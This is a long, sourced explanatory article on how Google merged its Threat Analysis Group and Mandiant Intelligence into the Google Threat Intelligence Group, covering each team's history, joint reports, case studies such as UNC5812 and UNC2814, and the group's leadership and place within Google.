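# The formation of the Google Threat Intelligence Group from Google's Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant Intelligence

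## The two teams before the merger

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers and covert influence campaigns. In a brochure on protecting Canadian elections, Google describes GTIG as the combination of two older teams, the Threat Analysis Group (TAG) and Mandiant Intelligence. Google set up TAG in 2010 to watch for attacks on the company and its users. Mandiant Intelligence was the research arm of Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022.

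Both teams worked on threat intelligence, which is information about who attacks computer systems, how and why, in a form that helps someone prevent or respond to an attack. For example, a company can check its own traffic against a list of the internet addresses from which a spying group controls its malware. Threat actors are the people or groups who carry out attacks or covert influence campaigns. One is Gallium, a Chinese-linked group that got into at least 53 organisations in 42 countries before Google disrupted it in early 2026, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally*. Attribution is the judgement that a particular group, or the state behind it, carried out an attack. In 2013, for example, Mandiant attributed years of break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army.

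The teams got much of their information in different ways. TAG could draw on telemetry, the technical signals that products such as Gmail, Android and Chrome record as they run. For example, TAG's director, Shane Huntley (2022), told Congress in *Google's efforts to identify and counter spyware* that in 2017 Google counted fewer than three dozen installations on Android devices of spyware related to Pegasus, the phone-hacking tool of the Israeli firm NSO Group. Mandiant relied heavily on incident response, the work of investigating a break-in at an organisation, removing the attacker and repairing the damage. Its staff were working on more than 150 live intrusions when Bushar (2021) addressed Congress on the firm's behalf in *Prepared Statement of Ron Bushar*.

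### Google's Threat Analysis Group

In mid-December 2009 Google found intruders in its corporate network. According to its public statement of 12 January 2010, *A new approach to China*, the attack came from China and the intruders stole intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies in technology, finance, media and chemicals. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders reached only two accounts, where they could see details such as the creation date and subject lines but not the text of messages.

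The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Google's investigators also found that, separately, outsiders had been routinely opening the Gmail accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. The outsiders did this without breaching Google, most likely by tricking the users into revealing their passwords or by putting malware on their computers. A security team that guarded only Google's own network would have had no reason to notice this activity.

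BusinessDay, reporting a briefing by Huntley, dates TAG's founding to 2010, after Aurora. Huntley's biography is consistent with this. CYBERSEC's *Shane Huntley*, a conference profile, has him joining Google that year from a technical post in Australian government cyber security, and CYBERSEC elsewhere calls him a cofounder of TAG. It is less clear how directly Aurora caused the founding. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, discussed Aurora at length in a speech and traced several changes at Google to it, including warnings to users whom states target, a bug-hunting team called Project Zero, and BeyondCorp, an overhaul of internal security that moved access checks from the edge of the company's network to the individual user and the data. He described TAG in the same speech but did not say that Aurora led to it.

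TAG's size is hard to follow over time. BusinessDay gives a staff of 55 in 2022. Google also often quoted the number of attacker groups TAG tracked, which was more than 270 from more than 50 countries. That figure goes back at least to November 2019, when it appeared in Huntley's blog post *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2019). The Record's *Google says it tracks 270 state-sponsored groups based across 50+ countries* (2021) shows that Google was still using it in October 2021, and Google gave it again in 2022. It is best read as a rough indication of scale, and it doesn't show whether TAG's work grew after 2019.

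TAG began with government-backed hacking, then added small teams for state disinformation, and later took on serious crime such as ransomware, in which attackers lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. Huntley told Congress that TAG had once needed sub-teams only for actors such as China, Russia and North Korea, but by 2022 it also had one for companies that sell hacking tools.

Users mostly encountered TAG through its warnings. When the team determined that a government-backed attacker had targeted someone's account, Google warned that person. Between July and September 2019 it sent more than 12,000 warnings to users in 149 countries, within about 10% of the number for the same months of 2017 and 2018. Over 90% of the targets had received an email meant to steal their password, typically a fake security alert leading to a fake login page. Google's *Updates about government-backed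 hacking and disinformation* (2020) gives only 1,755 warnings for April 2020, less than half the monthly average of the previous summer. By October 2021 the year's count had passed 50,000, an increase of nearly a third that a TAG analyst attributed mostly to one unusually large Russian campaign. The warnings were for attempted attacks, so the totals give little indication of how many accounts attackers got into.

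TAG could also get Google to block attackers from its products. Huntley's 2019 post describes one case involving Sandworm, a Russian group known for attacks on Ukraine and on the 2018 Winter Olympics. In September 2017 Sandworm put a fake version of a Ukrainian email app on Google's Play Store, and about 1,000 people installed it. That December TAG discovered the group uploading eight doctored apps aimed at South Korea, each with fewer than ten installations. TAG worked with Play Protect, the team behind Android's built-in malware scanner, to write detections for the malware. In November 2018 Sandworm tried a different approach, sending malicious emails to app developers in Ukraine. It broke into the systems of at least one developer, who had an app with more than 200,000 installations. It then hid a back door in a legitimate app, signed it with the developer's own key and uploaded it. Play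 Protect caught the app when it was uploaded, and no user received it.

Google countered influence campaigns differently, by closing accounts. In 2019 it terminated 15 YouTube channels tied to Russian operations in several African countries, and 28 channels and an advertising account that were pushing messages against the independence movement in Indonesian Papua. In May 2020 it began listing such removals in a quarterly bulletin. The raw totals need careful reading. Most of the more than a thousand YouTube channels in that spring's largest removal carried non-political spam, and only a small subset posted political material, mainly in Chinese.

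On 27 July 2022, Huntley testified to the House Intelligence Committee about commercial spyware. TAG was then tracking more than 30 companies that sold hacking or surveillance tools to governments. In 2021 it had discovered nine zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix), seven of which came from such companies. TAG found five of them, in Chrome and Android, in one investigation, and concluded with high confidence that the firm Cytrox had packaged them and sold them to at least eight governments. The targets included journalists and opposition politicians.

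Huntley distinguished firms like Cytrox, which sell a tool for the customer to operate, from "hack-for-hire" groups, which break into accounts themselves for a fee. TAG had published examples of hack-for-hire groups from India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. He asked Congress to consider a full ban on federal purchases of commercial spyware. His figures came from Google, and he used them to support a policy the company wanted, but earlier findings on Cytrox by Meta and the research group Citizen Lab agreed with TAG's.

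### Mandiant

Kevin Mandia, a former US Air Force officer, founded Red Cliff Consulting in 2004 and renamed it Mandiant two years later. The firm investigated breaches. For years it shared what it learned about the attackers largely with its clients alone, and it was cautious about attributing attacks to states. In 2010 it said publicly that the Chinese government might be authorising the intrusions it saw, but that nobody could determine to what extent.

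Three years later, Mandiant dropped that caution. Its report *APT1* (2013) described a single group that had stolen data from at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. The group stayed in a victim's network for an average of 356 days, based on the 91 victims for which Mandiant could work out the length of the intrusion. It took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months.

To attribute the attacks, Mandiant first located the operators. Over two years it recorded them logging in to their attack machines 1,905 times by remote desktop, a tool for controlling a distant computer. In 97% of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, and nearly all the internet addresses were in China. Mandiant traced the operators to four large networks in Shanghai, two of them serving the Pudong district. It then looked for an organisation there with a matching mission, skills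 and resources, and found Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, which has its headquarters in Pudong.

Mandiant based the first step on direct observation and inferred the second from how well the evidence fit. It acknowledged the limits of that inference by conceding "one other unlikely possibility", that some other secret, well-funded organisation was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. China's defence ministry had said a month earlier that accusing its military without conclusive evidence was "unprofessional and groundless".

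In *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, Mcwhorter (2013) explained that by publishing its report, the firm had set aside its traditional policy of non-disclosure and risked losing much of its ability to watch APT1, which was likely to change its methods after reading about them. With the report, Mandiant released more than 3,000 free indicators, which are technical traces, such as domain names and file fingerprints, that defenders can search for. Customers of its larger products already had these indicators.

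In December 2013 FireEye bought Mandiant for about $1 billion. *FireEye Makes a Big Acquisition* (Hackett, 2016) describes FireEye as best known for selling appliances that protect networks. In January 2016 FireEye bought iSIGHT Partners, a Texas firm founded in 2006 that worked only on threat intelligence, for $200 million plus up to $75 million if sales went well. SiliconANGLE's *FireEye acquires cyber threat intelligence startup iSIGHT Partners for up to $275m* (2016) notes that iSIGHT's chief executive had talked of a $1 billion valuation. But Denne and Crawford, in *FireEye gazes into threat intel market*, called FireEye's price the highest they had seen for a pure threat intelligence firm.

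Judging by the headcounts, a large part of Mandiant Intelligence's analyst force probably came from iSIGHT. Converge Digest reported at the time of the sale that iSIGHT had more than 250 intelligence experts in 17 countries, covering 29 languages. In 2021 Bushar put the whole firm's intelligence staff at over 200 analysts in more than 20 countries, speaking over 30 languages. The two teams look very similar in size and spread, but the counts are separated by five years of hiring and departures, and neither firm published a breakdown by origin. Mandiant was also doing intelligence work before iSIGHT joined, with Mcwhorter already managing director for threat intelligence when the firm exposed APT1.

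On 2 June 2021, FireEye announced that it would sell its products business and the FireEye name to a group of investors led by Symphony Technology Group for $1.2 billion (FireEye, 2021). It would keep research and incident response and sell its network, email, endpoint and cloud security products. The sale closed on 8 October, and the remaining company took the name Mandiant. Mandiant no longer owned the products that had been recording attacks on FireEye's customers, but the two companies agreed to keep sharing product telemetry and intelligence.

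### How the teams differed

TAG could look for attackers across Google's widely used products. VICE's *How Google Tracks Hackers* (2019) put Gmail at more than 1.5 billion active users, Chrome at more than a billion and Android at more than two billion phones. An attacker who targeted people through any of these might leave a trace that Google could find. It was much harder for TAG to see what the attacker did later inside the network of an unrelated company. Mandiant's investigators could see how intruders moved around such a network, how long they stayed and what they took, but only where Mandiant had access. Mandiant thought the 141 thefts it knew of were a small fraction of what APT1 had done.

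The teams also served different people. In a 2022 briefing that the *Manila Bulletin* covered, Huntley named "preventing Google from getting hacked" as one of TAG's main jobs, along with warning users. TAG also published reports and passed information to the police and other technology companies. Mandiant worked for clients that had suffered a breach or feared one, including companies and public bodies, and chose what to release to the wider public.

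TAG had no intelligence product to sell, so Google paid for it as part of protecting its own services. Mandiant charged for consulting and sold its intelligence by subscription, in a market that Denne and Crawford describe as one for "deep-pocketed customers" because the material is so expensive to produce. For 2021, Mandiant reported record fourth-quarter revenue from both lines and $483 million in revenue for the year, up 21%, but its operating loss equaled 73% of revenue.

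TAG could do more than Mandiant to stop an attacker who relied on Google's products. It could have accounts closed and malicious apps blocked, and a fix to Chrome or Android protected people who had never heard of the threat. Outside Google's products, it depended on other companies. When TAG found an exploit for Apple's iPhone software, for instance, it had to tell Apple and leave the fix to them. Mandiant could remove an intruder from a client's network and tell other customers what to look for, but it ran no mail service, browser or phone operating system that would let it protect everyone else. The most far-reaching step it could take was to expose attackers publicly, and Mandiant expected APT1 to respond by changing its techniques and continuing its operations.

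## How and why Google combined them

### The purchase of Mandiant

On 8 March 2022 Google (2022) announced that it had agreed to buy Mandiant for $23 a share in cash. The deal was worth about $5.4 billion, including Mandiant's net cash, or roughly eleven times Mandiant's 2021 revenue. Google may not have been the only bidder, as Mandiant had reportedly been in talks with Microsoft beforehand, according to Axios' *Google plans to let Mandiant be Mandiant* (2022).

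Google presented its purchase of Mandiant as a way to sell more security products and services to organisations. Google Cloud already had software for storing and searching a company's security records. Mandiant would add investigators, intelligence about attackers, and services for testing a client's defences and watching its network for intruders. Google did not mention TAG in the announcement.

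The sale closed on 12 September 2022. Mandiant joined Google Cloud and kept its brand, according to Google Cloud's *Google Completes Acquisition of Mandiant* (2022). In *Google + Mandiant*, Kurian (2022), the head of Google Cloud, wrote that Mandiant's intelligence staff worked in 22 countries and served customers in 80. He did not mention TAG. In 2022, Google publicly described a plan to put Mandiant's intelligence and services into Google Cloud's products, though it may already have been planning a joint team.

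### From joint reports to a joint name

TAG and Mandiant were publishing together within five months. In February 2023, they and Google's Trust & Safety teams, which protect its products from abuse, released *Fog of War*, a report on the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. TAG supplied figures on phishing (messages designed to steal passwords or deliver malware). Russian government-backed phishing of users in Ukraine was 250% higher in 2022 than in 2020, and phishing of users in NATO countries was more than 300% higher. Mandiant supplied evidence from inside networks that attackers had entered. It saw more destructive attacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years, and at least six different wipers (programs that erase data).

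According to Google's *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC*, the same three teams released another report shortly before the February 2024 Munich Security Conference. It covered Iranian-backed information operations during the Israel-Hamas war.

On 6 May 2024 Google launched Google Threat Intelligence, a subscription service distinct from the similarly named group (Potti and Joyce, *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence*, 2024). Sandra Joyce, who came from Mandiant, signed the announcement as vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, a title that could refer to the product, a team or both. CRN's *Google Cloud Unveils Threat Intelligence Offering* (2024) paraphrases Eric Doerr, vice president of engineering for Google Cloud Security, as saying that the launch was possible because Google and Mandiant had fully integrated their threat intelligence teams. His direct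 quotation is narrower: "Now we've integrated those processes and tools."

Later that month Kevin Mandia told Mandiant's employees in a letter that he would step down as chief executive and become an adviser on 31 May. He cited the progress of the integration and the leadership of Joyce, who ran intelligence, and Jurgen Kutscher, who ran consulting. They were taking over from him. The company gave the letter to the trade publication CRN for its article *Kevin Mandia Stepping Down As CEO At Google-Owned Mandiant*. Mandia stayed on the board of Google Public Sector, Google's business with governments.

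The day before Mandia's change of role, O'Donovan (2024), in *Supporting the UK General Election in 2024*, wrote of "our Google Threat Intelligence team", which tracked influence operations and spying campaigns. This is close to the group's present name. But the two older teams went on signing their research separately through the summer:

- On 18 July Mandiant published a report on APT41, a Chinese hacking group that had got into shipping, media, technology and car companies. Stokkel, Gerlings and colleagues (2024), in *APT41 Has Arisen From the DUST*, described the work as a collaboration with TAG.
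- On 14 August TAG published a report on Iranian phishing under its own name, Google Threat Analysis Group's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, U.S* (2024).
- On 10 September both teams signed a report on threats to Mexico. Blum and Vanderlee (2024), in *Insights on Cyber Threats Targeting Users and Enterprises in Mexico*, called it a "joint blog".

Eight days after the Mexico report, Google's Kent Walker told the US Senate that "we created the Google Threat Intelligence group", building on TAG and Mandiant Intelligence (Walker, 2024, *Written Testimony of Kent Walker*). At a Canadian parliamentary hearing on 10 October, YouTube's Lindsay Doyle also said that Google had created the group, but her colleague John Hultquist appeared as chief analyst of Mandiant Intelligence (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, 2024, *Evidence*).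 At a second hearing on 24 October, Google's Jeanette Patell said that the company had created the group "earlier this year" and introduced Shane Huntley as one of its senior directors, but the chair introduced him as senior director of TAG (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2024, *Evidence*).

On 28 October 2024 the group published a report under its own name, *Hybrid Russian Espionage and Influence Campaign Aims to Compromise Ukrainian Military Recruits*, in which it described itself as "consisting of Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG) and Mandiant". Walker and Patell had been more exact, naming Mandiant's intelligence arm rather than Mandiant as a whole.

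Google does not seem to have announced the group's founding, and the exact date is not public. Patell's remark places it in 2024, and Walker's testimony puts it no later than 18 September. Doerr's statement and O'Donovan's wording suggest that much of the reorganisation had happened by the end of May. There was quite possibly no single founding day, and Google may have merged tools and managers first and named the result later.

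### The argument for combining the teams

Google's argument is roughly that each team sees only part of an attack, and that analysts who combine the parts can find threats neither team would have found alone. Google could then use the findings to protect both the people who use its services and the organisations that pay for its security products.

The claim about partial views is the easiest to support. For the May 2024 launch, Potti and Joyce wrote that Google protected 4 billion devices and 1.5 billion email accounts and blocked 100 million phishing attempts a day. Mandiant carried out over 1,100 investigations a year, or about three a day. Google therefore saw far more attempted attacks, but learned much less about each one than Mandiant learned about the serious attacks it investigated.

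The Mexico report shows the same division on a smaller scale, with TAG mostly describing the start of extortion operations and Mandiant the rest. TAG found that three of the four financially motivated groups it had seen most often in the past year were initial access brokers for extortion groups, meaning they break into networks and sell the access. Mandiant had evidence of how intruders got in, such as through infected USB drives or malicious advertising, and of the ransomware and extortion that followed. But Blum and Vanderlee did not trace any broker's work to a particular ransomware victim, which would have shown more clearly what the teams gained by working together.

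Combining the two groups' evidence could reveal something new. For example, a Mandiant investigator might find malware on a client's server that takes instructions from a certain web domain. A colleague could then search for that domain in the phishing that Google has blocked, and might find that the attacker wrote to staff at a dozen other organisations the week before. Google could warn them before anyone breaks in. A search could also start with a suspicious email and lead to an old Mandiant case in which the same attacker got much further.

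Doerr made this claim to CRN: "Sometimes you'll see threats that you couldn't see without the triangulation." He had given an example eight months earlier in *The Gately Report* (Gately, 2023). An investigator at a client's site finds something alarming, works out what it is and enters it in Mandiant's database. Google's software then looks for a match among other customers and can block the threat within 30 minutes. Doerr said neither company could have done this alone.

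That may well be right, but his example is mainly about speed. The investigator has already found the threat, and Google gets the knowledge to other customers quickly. TAG plays no part, so the example is a good reason for Google to own Mandiant but a weaker one for merging Mandiant's analysts with TAG's.

Walker's Senate testimony comes closer to showing how Mandiant's research helped TAG. In May and June 2024, TAG detected an Iranian group, APT42, trying to get into the personal email of about a dozen people connected with President Biden or former President Trump. Walker identified this as APT42's "Cluster C" activity, a category from an earlier analysis on the blog where Mandiant publishes. The Mandiant research helped to place the attempts within a larger pattern of behaviour. But TAG had again found the attempts in Google's own systems, and it is hard to say whether it would have missed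 anything without Mandiant.

The figures from the launch don't settle the matter either. They give the size of each source, but the argument depends on how often the same attacker turns up in both, and Google gave no number for that.

The teams may not have needed to merge to get these benefits. They had already produced *Fog of War* and the APT41 report as separate teams, and rival companies share urgent findings too. Joyce recalled that after the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, her colleagues saw attackers trying common passwords against critical infrastructure across Europe and immediately called CrowdStrike, a competitor. A merged team should find such exchanges easier, because analysts can routinely search one another's records without first knowing that a case is important enough for a phone call. This is probably the best reason to merge rather than form a partnership.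 The benefit depends on how completely Google joined the underlying records, and the two teams' separate systems for tracking attackers outlasted the group's creation by well over a year. Google was only beginning to replace their parallel names when Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026).

Joyce described the merger to Mitchell (2025) in April 2025, in *Google Threat Intelligence explains China's evolving cyber tactics*. She said that buying Mandiant had given Google's defenders a broader view, and that "we put these two groups together and called it Google Threat Intelligence Group". The merged team looked for threats across Gmail, Android and Google Cloud, and its findings were used in Google Cloud's security products and the company's own defences. Joyce (2026) still described the group's purpose this way in June 2026, telling Congress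 in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* that it defended Google, its users and its customers by building "the most complete threat picture".

Google gave legislators a different reason in 2024. Walker told the Senate that the company had created the group in "furthering our commitment to protect elections", and Patell used almost the same words in Ottawa. Both spoke at hearings about foreign interference, in a year when more than 50 countries held national elections. The group's work did include elections, since both teams tracked influence campaigns and attempts to break into politicians' accounts. But Google had been bringing the teams together since at least the start of 2023, and Doerr and Joyce explained the combination to the technology press without mentioning elections. Elections seem more likely to have been one use for the new group, and perhaps a reason to present it to lawmakers when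 Google did, than the main cause of the merger.

### The UNC5812 case

The report of 28 October 2024 is a useful test because the combined group signed it as a single author. It describes a suspected Russian operation against Ukrainians who might soon be drafted. GTIG discovered the operation in September and named it UNC5812.

The operators ran a channel called "Civil Defense" on the messaging service Telegram, along with a website. They offered free software that would supposedly show potential conscripts where military recruiters were, using locations sent in by the public. Someone had registered the website in April, but the channel appeared only in early September. The operators probably paid established Ukrainian channels to promote theirs. A missile-alert channel with more than 80,000 subscribers promoted it on 18 September, and a news channel was still promoting it on 8 October.

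Anyone who installed the software got a decoy map with recruiters marked on it. The same user had added all the markers on a single day. The Windows version installed a program that steals saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Its makers sell it to anyone for $150 a month or $699 for life. The Android version tried to install a commercial back door that can read text messages, record sound and keystrokes, and track the phone's location. The website also advertised Mac and iPhone versions, but GTIG found only the Windows and Android versions available.

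The operation also spread propaganda. Its channel asked subscribers for videos of "unfair actions from territorial recruitment centers", and its website carried anti-mobilisation material. The Russian embassy in South Africa posted one of the operators' videos on X a day after they shared it, which GTIG treated as a sign of a shared focus. The post is suggestive, but the embassy could have found the video online, and GTIG kept the word "suspected" in its description of the operation.

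Google's products served mainly to protect users. GTIG added the websites, domains and files it found to Safe Browsing, which warns people who are about to open a dangerous page. Google also relied on Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, which checks apps even if they come from outside Google's store. The operators evidently saw Play Protect as an obstacle, because they made a video in Ukrainian showing victims how to turn it off. Their website said that keeping the app out of the official store protected users' anonymity. Safe Browsing could still warn Chrome users before they reached the site, even if they had turned Play Protect off. Google also gave its findings to the Ukrainian authorities, who blocked the website's address nationwide.

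Mandiant's clearest contribution is its way of tracking the operators. "UNC", short for "uncategorized", is Mandiant's label for a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet tied to a known group. Analysts can use it to group related domains, malware and behaviour before deciding who is responsible. In this case, GTIG used it to treat the malware and the propaganda as one operation while leaving open which Russian organisation, if any, was behind it.

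GTIG did not say which team found what, or what first drew attention to the channel. The operation ran on Telegram and on the operators' own site, so either team could have discovered it alone. TAG might have noticed the Android malware, or Mandiant's researchers might have come across the channel while watching Russian activity. The case is therefore much better evidence that a combined team can act on a discovery in several ways at once than that the teams made the discovery together. Ordinary users got protection through Safe Browsing and Play Protect, other defenders got a published list of domains and file fingerprints, and registered users of the Google Threat Intelligence product got a fuller collection. GTIG did not report how many people had installed the malware, so there is no way to judge how much harm these steps prevented.

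### The commercial motive and Mandiant's independence

Google also had a business reason to combine its intelligence. *The Mirage of Mandiant* (2022), a Security Boulevard commentary published soon after the purchase closed, argued that Mandiant's subscription services, especially its threat intelligence, would be "highly appealing" to Google and its cloud customers. It also quotes Jeff Reed, a Google Cloud vice president, praising Mandiant's relationships with companies and governments around the world, which are the organisations Google Cloud wants to sell to. By May 2024 Google was selling the combined intelligence, either alone or as part of its larger package of security software.

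The business and security reasons for the merger mostly support the same decisions, since customers will pay more for intelligence that finds more attackers. They can conflict over what to publish, because a company that charges for intelligence has some incentive to keep its best findings for subscribers. Mandiant had always faced this conflict, and its customers had the APT1 indicators before the public did. The merger changed more for TAG, which previously had no intelligence product and now belonged to a group whose findings went into one. Kurian promised in 2022 that Google would keep sharing Mandiant's research with organisations that don't use Google Cloud. The group's public reports are consistent with that promise, but outsiders can't see what it holds back.

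The other concern was Mandiant's independence. Mandiant had sold off FireEye's security products in October 2021, but eleven months later it was again part of a company that sold security products. Many of its clients used software from Google's competitors. They had reason to wonder whether an investigator working for Google would judge those products fairly, or would recommend Google's instead.

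Mandia replied that the deal would make his company better able to help customers whatever security tools they used, Axios reported in October 2022. When Google announced the purchase, it similarly described Mandiant's network-monitoring service as "agnostic" about a customer's existing equipment. Keeping the Mandiant brand also helped to reassure clients that they were still dealing with the same firm. When Mandia left, Novinson (2024), in *Mandiant's Sandra Joyce, Jurgen Kutscher Talk Post-Acquisition Growth, Innovations*, listed strategies for maintaining Mandiant's "mission and independence within Google" among the topics of an interview with Mandia's two successors. In Novinson's written summary, however, both describe what Mandiant gained. Joyce said that Google gave her analysts an "almost planetary view" of attackers, and Kutscher said that it gave his consultants access to engineers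 and a worldwide client base.

These answers deal with whether Mandiant would still work for clients who buy from other companies, which it had a strong commercial reason to do. They are less helpful in the harder case where Mandiant's investigators trace a client's breach to a flaw in a Google product and, as Google employees, have to decide how much to say publicly.

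## What the group includes, who leads it and where it sits in Google

Google's brochure on Canadian elections defines GTIG as TAG and Mandiant Intelligence combined. It describes the group's job as tracking and eliminating "entire classes of cyber threats" against Google's own platforms, their users and Google's paying customers, who came with Mandiant Intelligence.

Joyce told Congress in June 2026 that GTIG works closely with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google applies what GTIG learns from countering attackers to the safeguards on its AI models.

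### The product and the neighbouring teams

The group is distinct from Google Threat Intelligence, a subscription product with a similar name. For example, if a subscribing bank's security software flags an unfamiliar file, the bank can look the file up and get a single verdict on whether it is dangerous. According to Google Cloud's *Google Threat Intelligence*, the verdict combines Google's own data, Mandiant's research and the VirusTotal database. Google charges a flat annual rate that covers a set number of automated lookups. It sells three levels of subscription, plus a version for security vendors and telecoms companies that want to build the intelligence into their own products.

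Much of the human analysis in the product presumably comes from GTIG, since Mandiant's intelligence staff now belong to it. But Google still markets that analysis under the Mandiant name, offering customers help from "Mandiant's industry leading threat analysts". Joyce's title also varies within her testimony, from vice president of Google Threat Intelligence in the heading to vice president of the Google Threat Intelligence Group in the first paragraph.

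VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus programs flag it. It keeps the files, so it has become a malware database that researchers around the world search. Google's definition of GTIG doesn't include VirusTotal, and *Vicente Diaz*, SANS's profile of a Google threat analyst, refers to "the VirusTotal team" as a separate team. The product combines VirusTotal's data with GTIG's analysis.

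Project Zero looks for unknown flaws in software, including other companies' software, so that the makers can fix them before attackers exploit them. GTIG usually finds a flaw because an attacker is already using it. It can then give the captured attack to Project Zero, whose researchers can work out which flaw it exploits and whether similar ones remain.

Mandiant Consulting investigates breaches and advises clients. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) and *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) both list it and GTIG as separate contributors. Mandiant also still publishes under its own name. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026), released in September, draws on observations from both Mandiant and GTIG.

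Mandiant's investigators supply evidence from inside breached networks, and GTIG can tell them who the attackers probably are. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, for example, Mandiant responded to two cryptocurrency thefts, each worth several million dollars. In both, the thieves approached an employee on social media with an offer of freelance programming work and persuaded the employee to run malicious software. One victim used Google Cloud, where the thieves then switched off a second login check. The other used Amazon's cloud, where they probably stole the browser cookies that keep a user logged in. Google Cloud attributed both thefts to UNC4899, a group GTIG tracks and Google judges with high confidence to be North Korean.

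### How the teams handle a breach

The campaign that Google disrupted in February 2026 shows more fully who does what. Reuters called the attackers Gallium, and GTIG calls them UNC2814. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) follows the case from one client's server to a shutdown affecting dozens of countries.

Mandiant was already watching the client's network through its Mandiant Threat Defense monitoring service when an automated rule flagged a program on a server. The program had opened a command line with full administrator rights and run a command to confirm it had them. Mandiant's analysts investigated, judged this to be malicious and told the client. The intruder had moved to other machines and installed a previously unknown back door, GRIDTIDE, on a machine that held people's names, phone numbers, and voter and national ID numbers.

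GRIDTIDE received commands through a Google Sheets spreadsheet. It checked cell A1 every second, ran any command it found, and replaced the command with a note on the result. Files and other output could pass through the cells below. After 120 checks without a command, the malware waited five to ten minutes between checks, probably to attract less attention. The traffic looked like ordinary spreadsheet use, and the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Google's product.

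GTIG had been tracking UNC2814 since 2017, so it could recognize the break-in as part of a much larger campaign. By 18 February it had confirmed victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 more. It then led the shutdown, in which Google closed the attackers' accounts and Google Cloud projects and cut off their access to the spreadsheets. GTIG also worked with outside partners to disable the attackers' known servers and web domains, and it notified the victims.

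GTIG's report does not mention any blocking in Gmail or Chrome. If the attackers had used a phishing site, GTIG could have warned Chrome users through Safe Browsing, as in the UNC5812 case. Google says Safe Browsing protects over 5 billion devices. Google could also have closed any Gmail accounts the attackers were using.

Google Cloud sells the findings. Customers of Google Security Operations, its network-monitoring software, got rules for detecting the behaviour Mandiant had seen. But Google gave away the list of the attackers' domains and files, in the public report and in a collection for registered users of Google Threat Intelligence.

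This is better evidence for combining the teams' information than the UNC5812 case, because Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) credits Mandiant's investigation with speeding up its own. But that exchange was between GTIG and Mandiant's investigators, who could have shared findings with Mandiant's intelligence analysts before Google bought the firm. GTIG did not separate the work of its former TAG staff from that of its former Mandiant staff.

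### The leaders

Sandra Joyce, the vice president who leads the group, came from Mandiant. She worked in intelligence at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a US research organisation, from 2003 to 2015, according to her director's biography at Crane NXT. She then joined FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time. As an executive vice president of Mandiant, she oversaw the collection, analysis and publication of intelligence, as well as government relations and public policy, according to Aspen Digital. She therefore had experience dealing with legislators well before she testified for Google.

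Shane Huntley, a cofounder of TAG, is the most senior known leader from that team. CYBERSEC listed him for its 2026 conference as both chief technology officer and senior director of the combined organisation.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst, came from Mandiant and had earlier worked at iSIGHT. He created iSIGHT's cyber espionage reporting and led its work in that area before FireEye bought the firm, according to MIT Technology Review's *John Hultquist*. His team at iSIGHT discovered Sandworm, the Russian group whose fake apps TAG later found on Google's Play Store.

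Two sources each give Hultquist two titles. Google Cloud's *John Hultquist* lists him as "Chief Analyst, Mandiant Intelligence" under his name but as chief analyst at GTIG in the biography below. SecureWorld's *About the Speaker* puts the GTIG title under his name and the Mandiant Intelligence title in the biography. Since Mandiant Intelligence is now part of GTIG, these are probably an old and a new title for the same job.

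Jurgen Kutscher, who took over Mandiant Consulting when Kevin Mandia stepped down, is not part of the group. Mandiant's intelligence analysts and breach investigators therefore have different leaders, though both teams worked under Mandia until 2024.

The group's leaders come from both teams. Mandiant people hold the top post and the chief analyst's post, while a founder of TAG runs the technology. This would make sense if Google wanted both TAG's skill with Google's systems and Mandiant's experience of writing for customers. Google may also have chosen Joyce simply because she already ran what was probably the larger team. If the teams' headcounts from 2021 and 2022 held until the merger, about four-fifths of the combined staff came from Mandiant.

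These three appointments alone don't show whether former TAG and Mandiant analysts work in the same teams, or who decides what to do when protecting Google's users and serving its customers require different actions.

### Google Cloud or Google Security

Mandiant Intelligence joined Google through Google Cloud but TAG did not, so when Google combined them, it had to move at least one or create a group that spanned two divisions. Google does not seem to have said which it did, or who Joyce reports to.

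Two biographies of Sandra Joyce place her in different parts of Google. Institute for Security and Technology's *Sandra Joyce* describes her as head of Google Threat Intelligence "at Google Cloud". RSA Conference's *Sandra Joyce*, for a talk on 23 March 2026, lists her under "Google Security". The RSA biography appears to be later, since it describes her as retired from the US Air Force Reserve and the other describes her as still serving. That would suggest the group moved out of Google Cloud.

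However, Google Cloud's *Sandra Joyce*, a page for a 2026 company event, places her in Google Cloud. It is probably the most recent of the three sources, because it lists 27 years of intelligence experience for her and the other two list 26. But the organisers of a Google Cloud event might list any colleague under Google Cloud. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, lists her under "Google LLC", which doesn't show which division she is in, as both belong to that company.

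"Google Security" could refer to Google's central Privacy, Safety and Security team. *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025), a biography prepared for a congressional hearing, lists threat detection, analysis and countering abuse among the team's work, which sounds a lot like TAG's. The biography uses the past tense for Hansen's leadership of the team, but he still had the corresponding title two months later in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hansen, 2026). Neither source connects him with GTIG, so calling him Joyce's superior would be a guess.

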